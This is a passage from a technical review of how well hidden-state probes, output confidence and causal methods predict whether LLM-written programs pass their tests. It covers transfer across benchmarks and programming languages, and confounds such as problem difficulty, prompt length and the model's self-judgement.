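If "Yes" and "No" take up nearly all the probability, ranking programs by the probability of "Yes" is the same as ranking them by this weighted sum. Confidence is then a linear score like the probe's, but its weights come from the model's training on a wide variety of text and code rather than from 1,024 BigCodeBench programs.

Those programs are a weak basis for finding the right weights. Qwen3-Coder's hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, so a logistic regression can perfectly separate even 1,024 programs, whatever their labels. The labels on BigCodeBench are also only loosely related to the hidden states, as the low ceiling shows. Many directions therefore fit the training programs well, and some of them depend on features that are irrelevant to contest problems, such as which library a task uses. The layer that works best on BigCodeBench may also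 be the wrong one for LiveCodeBench.

Another method's result supports this explanation. Campos and colleagues restricted the probe to six directions that control whether the model answers "Yes" or "No", and fitted everything on BigCodeBench. The restricted probe scored 0.815 on LiveCodeBench, the same as confidence. So the hidden states contained the information, and BigCodeBench programs were enough to train a probe to use it once the probe was limited to fewer directions.

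Klassert's trees did much better on the same transfer, reaching an AUROC of 0.82 for the same model. They were trained on several times as many programs and used the model's state at the last code token as it wrote the program. They also always used the last layer, which removes the risk of choosing a layer that suits only BigCodeBench. However, 0.82 is the best of six results on the target, and the two studies filtered their programs differently. No one has tested which of these differences explains the gap. The 0.82 also only equals what Campos and colleagues got from confidence with no training.

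### Unseen programming languages

Bui and colleagues tested Openia on versions of the HumanEval tasks in eight programming languages. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote ten solutions per task in each language. The researchers trained the classifier on seven languages and tested it on the eighth. Its F1, averaged over the correct and incorrect classes in proportion to their size, ranged from 0.64 for shell scripts and 0.67 for Python to 0.88 for TypeScript. AutoProbe had a higher average F1 in the same test, at 0.80 compared with Openia's 0.76.

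Classifiers that used only the finished program text averaged 0.61 and 0.68. Openia's lead over them suggests that the hidden states of the model that wrote the program add information that carries over between languages. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because neither study reports pass rates for each language, and almost any method would get a high F1 on a language in which nearly all programs pass.

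The test tasks probably also leaked into the training data. The languages share the same 164 tasks, and neither study mentions keeping the test tasks out of training. If Openia learned from the Java and C++ programs that the model usually fails a certain task, it could predict failure for the Python programs by recognising the task. The task description would only need to produce similar hidden states across programming languages.

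Campos and colleagues avoided this leak by using the same split of problems for every language. They used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, fitted each method on one language and tested it on the other two. The table gives AUROC for program correctness. "Same language" is the average over the three languages, and "other language" is the average over the six combinations of training and test language.

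| Model | Method | Same language | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss | Linear probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss | LAT | 0.760 | 0.666 |

The linear probe has by far the largest lead over confidence when the language stays the same, 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.16 for gpt-oss. In another language, the lead shrinks to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, which is not statistically significant, and to almost nothing for gpt-oss. Confidence stays stable because it has no fitted weights and both columns average over the same three languages, since the six combinations test each language twice. The more important result is that the trained methods fall to a level close to confidence when the language changes.

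LAT is the exception for Qwen3-Coder. It starts lower than the linear probe but loses only 0.009 and stays significantly ahead of confidence, by 0.044. Campos and colleagues fitted it on one contrast pair per problem, which might keep it from learning features specific to one language. For gpt-oss, however, LAT loses 0.094 and ends up slightly below confidence.

The linear probe gets similar results without a prompt asking the model to judge the program. Fitted on the state of the last code token during generation, it scored 0.795 in other languages for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.779 for the judging prompt on the same programs. For gpt-oss it did slightly worse, at 0.673 compared with 0.704. A system could therefore score a program's correctness as soon as the program is finished, without a second pass through the model.

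Campos and colleagues cite two other works that also point to losses between programming languages. One is the risk assessment framework of Huang and colleagues. The other is *CodeCircuit* (2026), which predicts correctness from attribution graphs. These graphs map how a model's internal features influence one another and the output.

### Why confidence looked so weak in the small studies

Ribeiro and Devanbu found confidence unreliable. Its selection accuracy for Qwen2.5-Coder was 41.1% on BigCodeBench but only 6.7% on HumanEval. Campos and colleagues found confidence about as good as a transferred probe, or better. The two sets of experiments differ in what they measure, where the programs come from, and the models used to judge them.

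Much of the difference arises because the newer study uses pooled AUROC, which makes confidence look stronger. Ribeiro and Devanbu compare programs for the same task, whereas pooled AUROC also rewards a method for recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, the AUROC of Qwen3-Coder's confidence under language shift fell from 0.755 to 0.629. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.629 within problems corresponds to picking the correct program out of four in just under 40% of tasks, close to the 41.1% on BigCodeBench.

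The measure can't explain a result far below chance, such as the 6.7% on HumanEval. It probably matters who wrote the programs. Ribeiro and Devanbu compared a model's score for a reference solution with its scores for failed attempts by other language models. If a model tends to give higher scores to code that resembles its own, it will score the failed attempts above the reference solution. When all the programs are its own, this tendency raises all the scores together and leaves the ranking largely unchanged.

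The third reason may be model size, since the small studies used models with only seven or eight billion parameters. Bui and colleagues asked models of similar size to judge their own programs, and some apparently gave the same verdict every time. Magicoder judged 27% of its HumanEval programs correctly, exactly the share that fail, so it seems to have rejected all of them. Code Llama 13B judged 41% correctly, the share that pass, so it seems to have accepted all of them. The probability of "Yes" could still rank the programs usefully if it varied without crossing 50%, but Bui and colleagues report only the verdicts.

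Qwen3-Coder-30B does better on LiveCodeBench. It accepts 58% of its programs when 55% pass, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on passing and failing programs) is 74%. Size isn't the only factor, since gpt-oss-20b accepts only 45% of its LiveCodeBench programs when 80% pass. Letting it reason first, for about 1,100 tokens per program, slightly raised the AUROC of its confidence, from 0.68 to 0.73, on 498 programs in the three languages.

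## Problem difficulty, prompt length and other signals a probe may read instead

A language model solves some problems almost every time and others hardly ever. A probe can therefore predict many test results from the problem alone. The prompt's length and wording can help it identify the problem. A probe can also track the model's own assessment of a program, which often agrees with the tests but is not the same as correctness.

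Recognising the problem doesn't improve a probe's selection accuracy, which the small-scale studies measure, but it can raise the pooled AUROC, accuracy and F1 that most of the larger studies report.

### Counting 25 pairs

Suppose a model writes five programs for an easy problem, of which four are correct, and five for a hard problem, of which one is correct. A score that only recognises the problem gives every program for the easy problem a 1 and every program for the hard problem a 0. The five correct and five incorrect programs form 25 pairs, with half a point for a tie:

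| Correct program | Incorrect program | Pairs | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 4 × 4 = 16 | Correct one scores higher | 16 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 4 × 1 = 4 | Tie | 2 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 4 = 4 | Tie | 2 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | Incorrect one scores higher | 0 |

The score gets 20 out of 25 points, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.80. Its within-problem AUROC is 0.50, because that measure uses only the eight pairs in the two middle rows, and all eight are ties.

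In a larger test set, pairs within a problem make up a tiny share of the total. With 100 such easy problems and 100 hard ones, only 800 of the 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs are within a problem. The pooled AUROC is still 0.80. If the score ranked all 800 of these pairs correctly but did no better on the rest, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.8016.

The more pass rates vary between problems, the more a probe can raise its overall AUROC by recognising the problem. Recognising the problem would not help if half the programs passed on every problem, but it could raise AUROC to 1.0 if each problem's programs all passed or all failed. Within-problem AUROC would be undefined in the second case, because it can only be computed on problems with both correct and incorrect programs. A study should therefore report how many such problems it has.

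### A probe that has not seen the program

Campos and colleagues tested how much a probe gains from the program. They compared three probes: one on the last token of the prompt that asks for a program, before the model has written any code, one on the last token of the finished code, and one on the later prompt that asks whether the program is correct. All three scored the same programs for the LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. The table gives their AUROC for program correctness.

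| Model | Read-out position | Same language, pooled | Same language, within problem | Other language, pooled | Other language, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Last code token | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| gpt-oss | Before any code | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |
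| gpt-oss | Last code token | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| gpt-oss | Judging prompt | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |

For Qwen3-Coder in the same language, the probe given only the problem scores 0.891, and the one also given the program scores 0.886 with the judging prompt. A probe can therefore reach the high pooled scores for this model without any information about the program.

All candidates for a problem have the same prompt, so a probe that reads only the prompt should give them identical scores and a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. The measured values lie between 0.478 and 0.531, perhaps because small rounding differences break the ties at random. If so, this range roughly indicates the noise, and the values of 0.540 and 0.553 for Qwen3-Coder's judging prompt are barely above it.

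gpt-oss is different when the language stays the same. Seeing the program raises its pooled AUROC from 0.720 to more than 0.85, and the probes also rank programs for the same problem well. In the main experiments, the trained methods reach within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78 for this model. gpt-oss reasons before it writes, so its success may depend more on how each attempt goes and less on the problem.

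This advantage disappears when the programming language changes. In the main experiments, within-problem AUROC under language shift is only 0.58 to 0.64 for all methods and both models, while pooled AUROC is 0.67 to 0.81.

The probes for the two models also degrade differently in transfer. At the last code token, Qwen3-Coder's pooled AUROC falls by 0.10, but its within-problem AUROC stays at about 0.62. Its probe mainly becomes worse at predicting which problems the model will solve. For gpt-oss, within-problem AUROC falls by 0.16, so the probe loses much of its ability to distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem.

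### Removing the effect of prompt length

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, also probed the last prompt token, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model's first attempt passed on 40.1% of tasks. With only one program per task, the AUROC always compares programs from different tasks, so it measures only how well the probe recognises tasks the model will solve.

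The probe is a logistic regression on the main components of the hidden state. Its average AUROC over 50 random splits was 0.881. Di Cicco chose the layer separately in each split, using only the training tasks.

The number of tokens in the prompt also predicts the test result to some extent. A logistic regression on this number alone scored 0.657. To find out how much the probe depends on it, Di Cicco used residualisation, which removes from each coordinate of the hidden state the part that a straight line can predict from prompt length. For coordinate j and a prompt of L tokens, the remainder is

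rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼL)

where linear regression on the training tasks supplies aⱼ and bⱼ. Suppose the line for one coordinate is 1 + 0.002L. For a prompt of 500 tokens it predicts 2.0, and if the actual value is 2.3, the remainder is 0.3. A new probe fitted on these remainders had an AUROC of 0.842, only 0.039 lower than before.

Subtracting a straight-line fit on prompt length can't remove a curved relationship, so a coordinate that grew with the square of the length would still depend on it. Di Cicco therefore also fitted a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network on prompt length alone. None did better than 0.657, so length in any form is very unlikely to explain 0.842 by itself. Subtracting the straight-line fit may also remove too much, since some information about difficulty would be lost along with length if harder problems need longer descriptions.

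A probe could also recognise which contest site a LiveCodeBench problem comes from, or which of the three difficulty levels it has. Di Cicco limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and an answer that reaches this limit before the program is complete will fail. The probe might therefore partly predict the length of the answer, which is separate from the length of the prompt.

In an earlier version of the paper, prompt length alone predicted the test result better, with an AUROC of about 0.72. Only 14.0% of first attempts passed in that version, but 29.1% of the remaining tasks passed at the second attempt, after the model had seen the error message. This suggests that many first attempts failed for reasons that were easy to fix and had little to do with the difficulty of the task. In the latest version, only 5.3% of the remaining tasks passed at the second attempt. The different labels may explain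 why prompt length now predicts the result less well. Di Cicco also dropped a claim about a direction for successful repairs, because the new data contain only 14 successful second attempts.

### Word counts and reasoning effort

Prompt length turns out to be a weak competitor. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared prompt-only probes with TF-IDF, which represents a prompt by its words and gives more weight to words that are frequent in this prompt but rare in others. A logistic regression on these weights never uses the model's hidden states. On LiveCodeBench, the task was to predict whether at least one of five attempts would pass. These are the AUROC values:

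| Model | Problems solved | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The word weights score within 0.06 of the probe for every model in the table, and slightly higher than the probe for DeepSeek's model. The smallest model solves about 14% of the 341 test problems, so its AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, and a difference of 0.05 is small relative to that error. The probe's lead can be larger on maths. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe scored 0.84 and the word weights scored 0.64.

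Controlling only for length would therefore miss most of what a simple text classifier can learn from a LiveCodeBench prompt. A good part of the 0.842 that Di Cicco's residualised probe scored may come from wording. However, the two studies use different models and targets, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that a probe on the same hidden states predicts difficulty for people better than difficulty for the model. They used maths competition problems whose difficulty for secondary school students is known. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty, but 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

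More reasoning makes a model's success on maths harder to predict from the prompt. As gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On LiveCodeBench, the AUROC stayed between 0.67 and 0.71, close to the 0.720 that Campos and colleagues found for this model.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe fitted on maths works on code, but they cite a test of transfer in natural language by Cencerrado and colleagues (2025). *No Answer Needed* fitted a difference-of-means direction to a model's hidden states after it had read trivia questions but before it answered them. The direction also predicted success on other factual questions, but its AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Predicting which questions a model will get right therefore also depends on the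 kind of task. For models that sometimes replied "I don't know", this reply correlated strongly with the score along the direction, which suggests that the direction reflects the model's confidence.

### Following the model's own judgement

If a model usually recognises its correct answers, a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers will also separate answers the model believes from those it doubts. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 3 if the model believes the answer and −3 if it doesn't. If the model believes 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the average state is (1, 2.4) for correct answers and (−1, −1.2) for wrong ones, and the difference between these means is (2, 3.6).

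With this direction, a correct answer that the model rejects scores 2 − 10.8 = −8.8, while a wrong answer that it believes scores 8.8, so every such pair is ranked in the wrong order. The direction's AUROC is still 0.97, because these pairs make up only 10% × 30% = 3% of the total and it ranks all the others correctly.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for this effect in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about maths and film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept one correct and one wrong answer to each question, recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer, and only then asked the model whether the answer was correct. Lu analysed only the questions where the model gave a clear yes or no for both answers.

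Lu computed directions from the mean difference between correct and wrong answers in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model believed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874. The fitting labels depended only on whether an answer was correct, so the directions picked up the model's judgement through its correlation with correctness. Question difficulty can't explain this ranking, because each question supplied one correct and one wrong answer.

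Lu then tried to separate the two signals. To find the judgement direction, Lu subtracted the average state of rejected answers from that of believed answers, separately for correct and wrong answers, and averaged the two results. The correctness direction comes from the same calculation with judgement and correctness swapped. In the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441 on cases where judgement and truth disagree, so it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. The gap between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted the scores for answer length and likelihood.

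Results below chance can arise when the correctness and judgement directions partly overlap, even if the hidden states contain information about the truth. The model's judgement that an answer is correct then also shifts the hidden state along the correctness direction, and this shift can outweigh the effect of actual correctness. A method that corrects for the overlap might do better, but Lu tested only directions computed from averages. The experiment also covered maths and films, not code, and didn't measure how often such disagreements occur in ordinary use.

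A model's judgement of code often differs from the test results. Qwen3-Coder's high acceptance rate on BigCodeBench and its balanced accuracy of 58.3% imply that it accepts about 65% of the failing programs and rejects about 18% of the passing ones, so its judgement differs from the test results on about 46% of all programs. A probe that followed the model's judgement would do badly here, which may partly explain the low AUROCs on this benchmark.

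Predicting when the model's verdict is wrong requires more than knowing the verdict. On LiveCodeBench, the linear probes of Campos and colleagues predicted this with an AUROC of 0.699 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.829 for gpt-oss, compared with 0.672 and 0.569 for the model's confidence in its verdict. When the probes were fitted on one benchmark and tested on the other, they scored between 0.476 and 0.516, no better than guessing. Probes for program correctness scored 0.575 to 0.697 in the same transfer. This fits Lu's finding that the model's judgement carries over better than information about when that judgement is wrong. However, recognising familiar problem types could produce a similar pattern, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

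### What a convincing test would control for

Comparing only programs for the same problem removes difficulty as a signal, but the programs still differ in visible ways. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside code, where a probe chose one of four answers to each question. On the 39 test questions with both correct and incorrect answers, it chose a correct one 34 times, compared with an expected 23 for random choice. A selector without access to hidden states chose correctly 35 times, using only the answer's length, whether the answer had reached the token limit, and whether it contained a line with a final answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a simple length rule was better than both probes at finding errors in reasoning in all 20 runs of a pooled evaluation.

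Each alternative signal needs its own control:

| Possible signal | Control | Evidence that the probe uses more than this signal |
|---|---|---|
| Problem difficulty | Compare programs for the same problem | Within-problem AUROC is clearly above 0.5 |
| Length and wording of the prompt | Fit a text classifier on the prompt and a probe on its last token | The probe that has seen the program beats both |
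| Length or incompleteness of the program | Fit a classifier on these properties alone | The probe ranks programs for the same problem better |
| The model's own judgement | Select programs on which the verdict and the tests disagree | Rejected programs that pass score above accepted programs that fail |
| Authorship | Use candidates from a single model | The ranking remains better than chance |

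To test a claim about transfer, the competing classifiers have to be fitted on the same benchmark or language as the probe and tested on the same new one. A text classifier that learns the vocabulary of contest problems may be useless on library tasks. If it fails there and the probe doesn't, that is better evidence for the probe than a small lead over the classifier on the original benchmark.

These tests are still needed when a probe is fitted on contrast pairs. Campos and colleagues fitted LAT on one passing and one failing program per problem, so difficulty was equal within every pair. Under language shift, LAT reached a pooled AUROC of 0.799 for Qwen3-Coder, but its within-problem AUROC was at most 0.64. A direction that separates the programs in a pair can also vary with difficulty across problems.

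Uncertainty estimates must also account for which programs solve the same problem. Ten programs for one problem share its difficulty and often the same mistake, so they are not ten independent tests. Campos and colleagues therefore resample the test set by whole problems. Their Python test set for Qwen3-Coder has 1,423 programs but only 178 problems, and the number of problems has more effect on the uncertainty in a pooled AUROC.

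### When predicting difficulty is enough

A score that only tracks problem difficulty can still be useful. In the example with ten programs, suppose a user has to accept five without running any tests. Going by the score, the user would take the five for the easy problem, four of which are correct, while a random choice of five would include 2.5 correct programs on average. But if the user has to choose one program for each problem, the score does no better than a random choice.

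A prompt-only probe also works before the model has spent any tokens on an answer, so a system can use it to decide which model should get the problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of five model settings. Their system sends a problem to the setting with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the setting's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ determines how much cost matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b with high reasoning effort at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, it matched the best model's 93.3% at 37% lower cost. On GSM8K, where the models did about equally well, it mostly saved money by choosing a cheap one. All of these tests were on maths, so the savings on code are unknown.

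Predictions about whole problems may also transfer better than predictions about single programs. Campos and colleagues averaged each method's scores over several programs for a problem to predict whether at least half of the problem's programs would pass. Qwen3-Coder's linear probe, fitted on BigCodeBench, reached an AUROC of 0.884 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.697 for single programs. Part of the gain probably comes from averaging, which reduces noise in the scores. When the probe was fitted on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, it reached only 0.638. Averaged output confidence, which needs no labelled programs, reached 0.872 on LiveCodeBench and 0.670 on BigCodeBench.

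## Experiments that change the hidden state

A probe can predict correctness from a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the later layers compute the model's answer from only the first. If the second number happens to be high for most correct programs on one benchmark, the probe will give it weight, even though changing it would not affect the answer. On another benchmark, the second number may be unrelated to correctness, which would make the probe's ranking worse. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that high accuracy alone can't rule this out.

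Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the hidden state and letting the model continue. In some experiments, they copy part of the model's state for one program into its state for another and check whether its verdict changes. In others, they add a correctness direction while the model writes a program, then run the tests.

### Why causally used directions might transfer better

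In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate whether those answers are right. A model that solves a task by computing some intermediate quantity must compute the same quantity on unfamiliar inputs to get them right too. A feature that merely accompanied correct answers on familiar inputs may not do so on unfamiliar ones.

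They tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five natural-language tasks. In one of them, the model had to decide whether an item's price lay between two bounds. A probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.955. When they changed the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, even though the numerical comparison was the same. The AUROC of their main causal method, counterfactual simulation, fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. This method did best in 8 of 10 altered settings like this one. A second causal method, value probing, was often weaker.

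Code is a harder case than the price task, where the researchers knew the model had to make two comparisons. For MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, they had only a rough account of the mechanism, and the causal methods did no better than output confidence on familiar inputs. Nobody has worked out the steps by which a model judges a program, so Campos and colleagues assume only that the hidden state contains a "Yes" or "No" assessment that determines the verdict.

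### Distributed alignment search

Campos and colleagues use distributed alignment search to locate this assessment. The method learns which part of the hidden state controls the output. They compare it to debugging, where a programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same point, copies a variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the first run then produces the output expected from the second, the variable controls the output. A language model has no named variables, so the method has to learn what to copy.

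The model reads two programs, a base b and a source s, each followed by the question whether the program is correct. Let h(b) and h(s) be the hidden states at the last prompt token in one layer. The swap replaces h(b) with

h′ = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

where R is a matrix whose k columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. These columns span a k-dimensional subspace. The new state h′ matches the source inside this subspace and the base everywhere else.

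For example, if h(b) = (1, 2), h(s) = (6, 2) and R has the single column (0.6, 0.8), then the base has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along this direction, and the source has 5.2. The swap adds the difference, 3, along the direction, which gives h′ = (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). This state has the source's value, 5.2, along the direction, and its component at right angles to the direction is the same as the base's.

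During training, Campos and colleagues keep the language model fixed and adjust R until the swap gives the base the source's verdict. The swap should therefore reverse the model's answer only when the two verdicts differ. They use a subspace of six dimensions, chosen in a preliminary comparison. They form up to 20,480 pairs from 1,024 programs that the model classified correctly, so in training "Yes" always means a passing program and "No" a failing one. Each layer needs its own subspace and several hours on a graphics card, so they test only a handful of layers per model.

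Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on held-out programs that produce the intended verdict. A high value means that the subspace controls the verdict, but the verdict may still disagree with the tests. A high value also doesn't prove that the model normally stores its assessment there, because a swap can act through pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

### Two scores from one subspace

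Counterfactual simulation scores a program by using it as the source for 16 fixed base programs. For verdict correctness the score is

c(s) = (1/16) Σ_b p_{b←s}(v(s))

where v(s) is the model's verdict on the program s, and p_{b←s}(v(s)) is the probability of that same verdict for base b after the swap. For program correctness, "Yes" takes the place of v(s). Suppose the model accepts two programs. If one brings the bases to "Yes" with an average probability of 0.95 and the other with only 0.60, the first verdict gets the higher score. Each score costs 16 extra passes through part of the model.

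The value probe is a logistic regression on the six numbers Rᵀh(s) and needs no extra passes. For verdict correctness, Campos and colleagues fit it on correctly judged programs to predict "Yes" or "No" and use |p − ½| as the score, where p is the predicted probability of "Yes". A p of 0.95 and a p of 0.05 both score 0.45, whereas 0.60 scores 0.10. Because the training data contains no wrong verdicts, the probe works only if wrong verdicts tend to come from states near the boundary between "Yes" and "No". The ordinary probe is trained on both right and wrong verdicts, so it doesn't depend on this condition.

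### Trusting the verdict in another language

The table gives AUROC for verdict correctness on LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, averaged the same way as the results for program correctness.

| Model | Method | Same language | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Linear probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 |
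| Qwen3-Coder | Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss | Linear probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss | Value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the three trained methods perform similarly until the language changes, when the ordinary probe loses 0.093 and the two causal methods lose 0.031. Campos and colleagues compared the value probe with the better of the ordinary probe and confidence for each pair of languages. The value probe led by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021, and it led on all three splits of the problems. In 13 of 18 combinations of language pair and split, it did better at most of its layers than the ordinary probe did at its best one, so the lead doesn't come from an unlucky choice of layer for the ordinary probe.

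Once the subspace is known, the swap adds nothing, since reading six numbers works as well as 16 further passes. The subspace's small size doesn't explain the result either. At the same layer, value probes on three random six-dimensional subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in other languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned one. But six random directions out of about two thousand will miss most of what the hidden state contains, so they are easy to beat. Six directions fitted to predict the verdict, without any swaps, would be a stronger baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

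Within a single problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder score between 0.616 and 0.618 in other languages, so the causal methods are no better at finding the programs the model misjudges. Their gain comes from recognising problems on which the model is an unreliable judge. For predicting program correctness, they had no significant lead over the best other method.

### Control without prediction

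On gpt-oss, neither causal method does significantly better than the best alternative. Counterfactual simulation has the highest average, but its standard deviation over the three splits is 0.17 for one pair of languages.

The subspaces that best controlled gpt-oss's verdict were nearly useless for predicting whether the verdict was right. In layers 17 to 21, between 91% and 95% of swaps produced the intended verdict, but the value probe scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in other languages, no better than random subspaces. In layers 11 and 13, only 54% to 64% of swaps worked, and the value probe scored 0.56 to 0.68. In Qwen3-Coder, subspaces where 95% of swaps worked still predicted whether the verdict was right.

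This can happen when a model is equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts. Suppose the subspace contains 3 for every program the model accepts and −3 for every program it rejects. Copying this number would always transfer the verdict, but |p − ½| would be the same for every program, so AUROC would be 0.5. The near-chance results for gpt-oss's confidence in its verdict, around 0.54, fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues similarly found a few representations in natural language that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

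Evidence of a causal role does not replace testing the probe on labelled programs. Campos and colleagues choose layers by how well they predict on held-out programs, without considering interchange accuracy.

### Trusting the verdict on another benchmark

Changing the benchmark does more damage than changing the language:

| Model | Method | LiveCodeBench, fitted on itself | LiveCodeBench, from BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench, fitted on itself | BigCodeBench, from LiveCodeBench |
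|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.555 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Linear probe | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.639 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Value probe | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.579 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss | Linear probe | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.478 |
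| gpt-oss | Counterfactual simulation | 0.779 | 0.556 | 0.601 | 0.572 |
| gpt-oss | Value probe | 0.695 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

When Qwen3-Coder's probe is trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, it falls to chance without the learned subspace. With the subspace, it does only about as well as confidence. In the other direction, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scores below 0.5 and below confidence.

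One reason may be that a "Yes" from Qwen3-Coder is much less reliable on library tasks. The pass rates and acceptance rates that Campos and colleagues report imply that on LiveCodeBench about 76% of its "Yes" verdicts and 74% of its "No" verdicts are right. On BigCodeBench, "No" is still right 74% of the time, but "Yes" only 46%. A score that rated every "Yes" as more likely to be right than every "No" would have an AUROC of about 0.52 on LiveCodeBench and 0.39 on BigCodeBench. Even a moderate tendency to rate "Yes" verdicts higher could therefore push a transferred predictor below 0.5, though it would do no harm on the benchmark used for fitting.

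### Steering a model towards correct code

Steering means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how far the hidden state moves along v, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. If v points towards correctness and the model uses it when writing code, a positive α might make more programs pass their tests. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt.

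*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, claims that a single direction mediates code correctness in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. On MBPP+, adding the direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 11.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

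The abstract gives these gains without a baseline, so it is unclear whether they are relative or in percentage points. For a model that solves 60% of tasks, a gain of 15.6% would mean 69.4% if it is relative and 75.6% if it is in percentage points. "Up to" also suggests that the figure comes from the best of several settings. If the researchers picked the layer and strength on the same tasks they report, part of the gain would be luck. The abstract reports no comparison with random directions and no results on a second benchmark, so it doesn't establish that the gain is specific to this direction or that it would carry over.

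### Diffusion models can be read but not repaired

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found no dependable gain from steering diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over many steps. These models should suit steering well, because a signal can appear while much of the program can still change.

A mean-difference probe, fitted to hidden states averaged over the response, could predict correctness in all six models. Its within-problem AUROC peaked at about 0.68 in the weakest model and 0.82 in the strongest. In DiffuCoder-7B, the probe could also separate programs that differed only by a small edit, such as "less than" changed to "at most", with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. But the probe had no real advantage over the model's own confidence. On 19 problems, the probe scored 0.842 and the best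 confidence measure scored 0.838.

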